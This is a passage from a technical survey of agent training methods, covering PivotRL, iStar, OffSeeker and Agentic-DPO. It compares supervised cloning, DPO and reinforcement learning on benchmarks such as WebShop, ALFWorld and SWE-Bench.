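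*PivotRL* (2026) gives a clearer comparison. Like training on expert–agent pairs, it starts from states in expert recordings, but it scores the agent's actions there. A frozen copy of the starting model first proposes several actions at each state, and a program or a judging model decides which are acceptable. The method keeps difficult states where some proposals pass and others fail. GRPO then trains the agent at those states to make acceptable actions more likely.

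The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.35 |
| SFT on the same data | 58.44 |
| Reward only for an exact match with the expert, all states | 57.34 |
| Reward for any acceptable action, all states | 59.68 |
| Reward for any acceptable action, selected states | 63.81 |

Using GRPO to reward exact matches with the expert's action relies on the same information as an expert–agent pair, and it did slightly worse than cloning. This result doesn't directly apply to the DPO loss, because the agent learns nothing from GRPO at a state where none of its sampled actions matches the expert's, whereas a pair always contains the expert's action. *PivotRL* found that 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no training signal because every sample passed or every sample failed.

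Accepting several actions also avoids penalising good alternatives. Suppose the agent checks the order first 30% of the time, checks the profile first 10% of the time, and does something unacceptable the other 60%. If both lookups earn a reward of 1 and beta is 1, the ideal policy raises them to 48% and 16%, so their ratio stays at three to one. Training on an expert–agent pair in which the expert checked the profile first would lower that ratio, even though both lookups are acceptable. *PivotRL* proves that, under its reward, the ideal policy preserves the ratios among acceptable actions and among unacceptable ones.

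An agent trained with a poor reward can do worse than one trained without a reward. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, PivotRL scored 32.67%, while cloning on the same data scored 37.40%. PivotRL's reward there checked only the name of the tool, so an edit to the wrong line could earn the full reward. PivotRL reached its score with about 133,000 turns of interaction, compared with 542,000 for reinforcement learning on complete attempts, but cloning scored higher and needed no such interaction.

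PivotRL also preserved other abilities better than cloning did. On eight benchmarks outside the training domains, including mathematics and translation, cloning lowered scores by 9.83 points on average, while PivotRL raised them by 0.21. Much of the decline from cloning came from training on terminal commands, which cut the score on one mathematics test from 86.04% to 21.56%.

Interaction can help even without a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* uses the results of the agent's own actions in one of two ways. Implicit world modelling first trains the model to predict the result of each action, then to clone the expert. Self-reflection uses the results to have the model explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it on the explanation and the expert's action.

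The paper also tests DPO on pairs of expert and non-expert actions, so it is a useful outside check on the method. The success rates below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| DPO, best point before collapse | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Implicit world modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

DPO beat cloning on both benchmarks, but training collapsed within tens of updates, and the scores given for DPO are its best from before the collapse. For ALFWorld, the alternatives to the expert's action were eight actions drawn at random from those the environment allowed at each state, rather than the agent's own mistakes. Many would have been easy to reject, and such pairs can cause the squeezing effect. The experiment shows that plain DPO is fragile on such pairs, but it doesn't test Agentic-DPO's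 filter and anchor.

Seeing the results of actions also helped on ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, where the same model scored 63.3% after cloning and 78.1% after implicit world modelling. When the environment did provide a reward, GRPO reached higher final scores starting from models trained with either method than starting from cloned ones.

The DPO loss can also supply rewards within online reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduce a method of this kind called iStar. The agent attempts each task several times, and the final rewards determine which attempts are better. A second model learns from pairs of better and worse attempts with a DPO loss over all their turns. Its implicit reward then gives every action a score:

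$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the current update. The agent's update combines this score with the final reward, so an action can get credit for itself as well as for the attempt it belongs to.

Liu and colleagues added iStar to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual box-pushing puzzle, averaged over three runs. On simulated social conversations, ordinary GRPO did substantially better than multi-turn DPO alone. Adding iStar raised GRPO's goal score in hard conversations with GPT-4o from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10. Liu and colleagues call this a 48% increase, but it is 0.48 points, or about 7%.

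These experiments also suggest that StepAgent's reinforcement learning baseline, PPO, was weak. PPO raised the average reward on WebShop by 0.6 points in Deng and colleagues' test and by 39.3 points, from 47.3 to 86.6, in Liu and colleagues'. The models and starting points differed, and a cloned model has less room to improve. Even so, StepAgent's lead over PPO is poor evidence that training on pairs can replace online training.

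### The case for training offline

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary to train a strong research agent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and answer difficult questions, using 33,000 trajectories for SFT and 21,000 pairs for DPO. The table compares this model with WebExplorer, which is the same size but was trained with reinforcement learning.

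| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each model leads on three benchmarks, so offline training was competitive at this size. But most of OffSeeker's strength came from SFT on a large, carefully filtered dataset, and DPO added only 2.2 points on average. The DPO pairs also relied on a reward signal, because each compared two complete attempts by the model that a language-model judge had scored.

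Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on the larger models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. It raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English one. For the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive, it lowered the Chinese score from 15.7 to 15.1 and raised the English one from 5.6 to 6.3.

Offline training is clearly cheaper. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, 50 GRPO steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but this seems to exclude the live web searches used to collect its data. However, many later training runs can reuse those trajectories, whereas online training has to search again each time.

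Agentic-DPO's results on another benchmark suggest that offline training needn't make an agent narrower. Chen and Yuille trained their 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use dialogues, then tested it on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of function calls, without further training. On the part built from real users' requests, the model scored 56.11 before training, 51.54 after SFT and 57.18 after Agentic-DPO. On the other part, it scored 82.66, 81.87 and 84.17 respectively.

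The gains over the untrained model are small, and Chen and Yuille give no standard deviations for them. The comparison also leaves out SFT with rewritten copies, so the augmentation, rather than DPO, may have prevented the loss. Still, the model trained without interacting with an environment and kept its general tool-calling ability on tasks that its recordings didn't cover.
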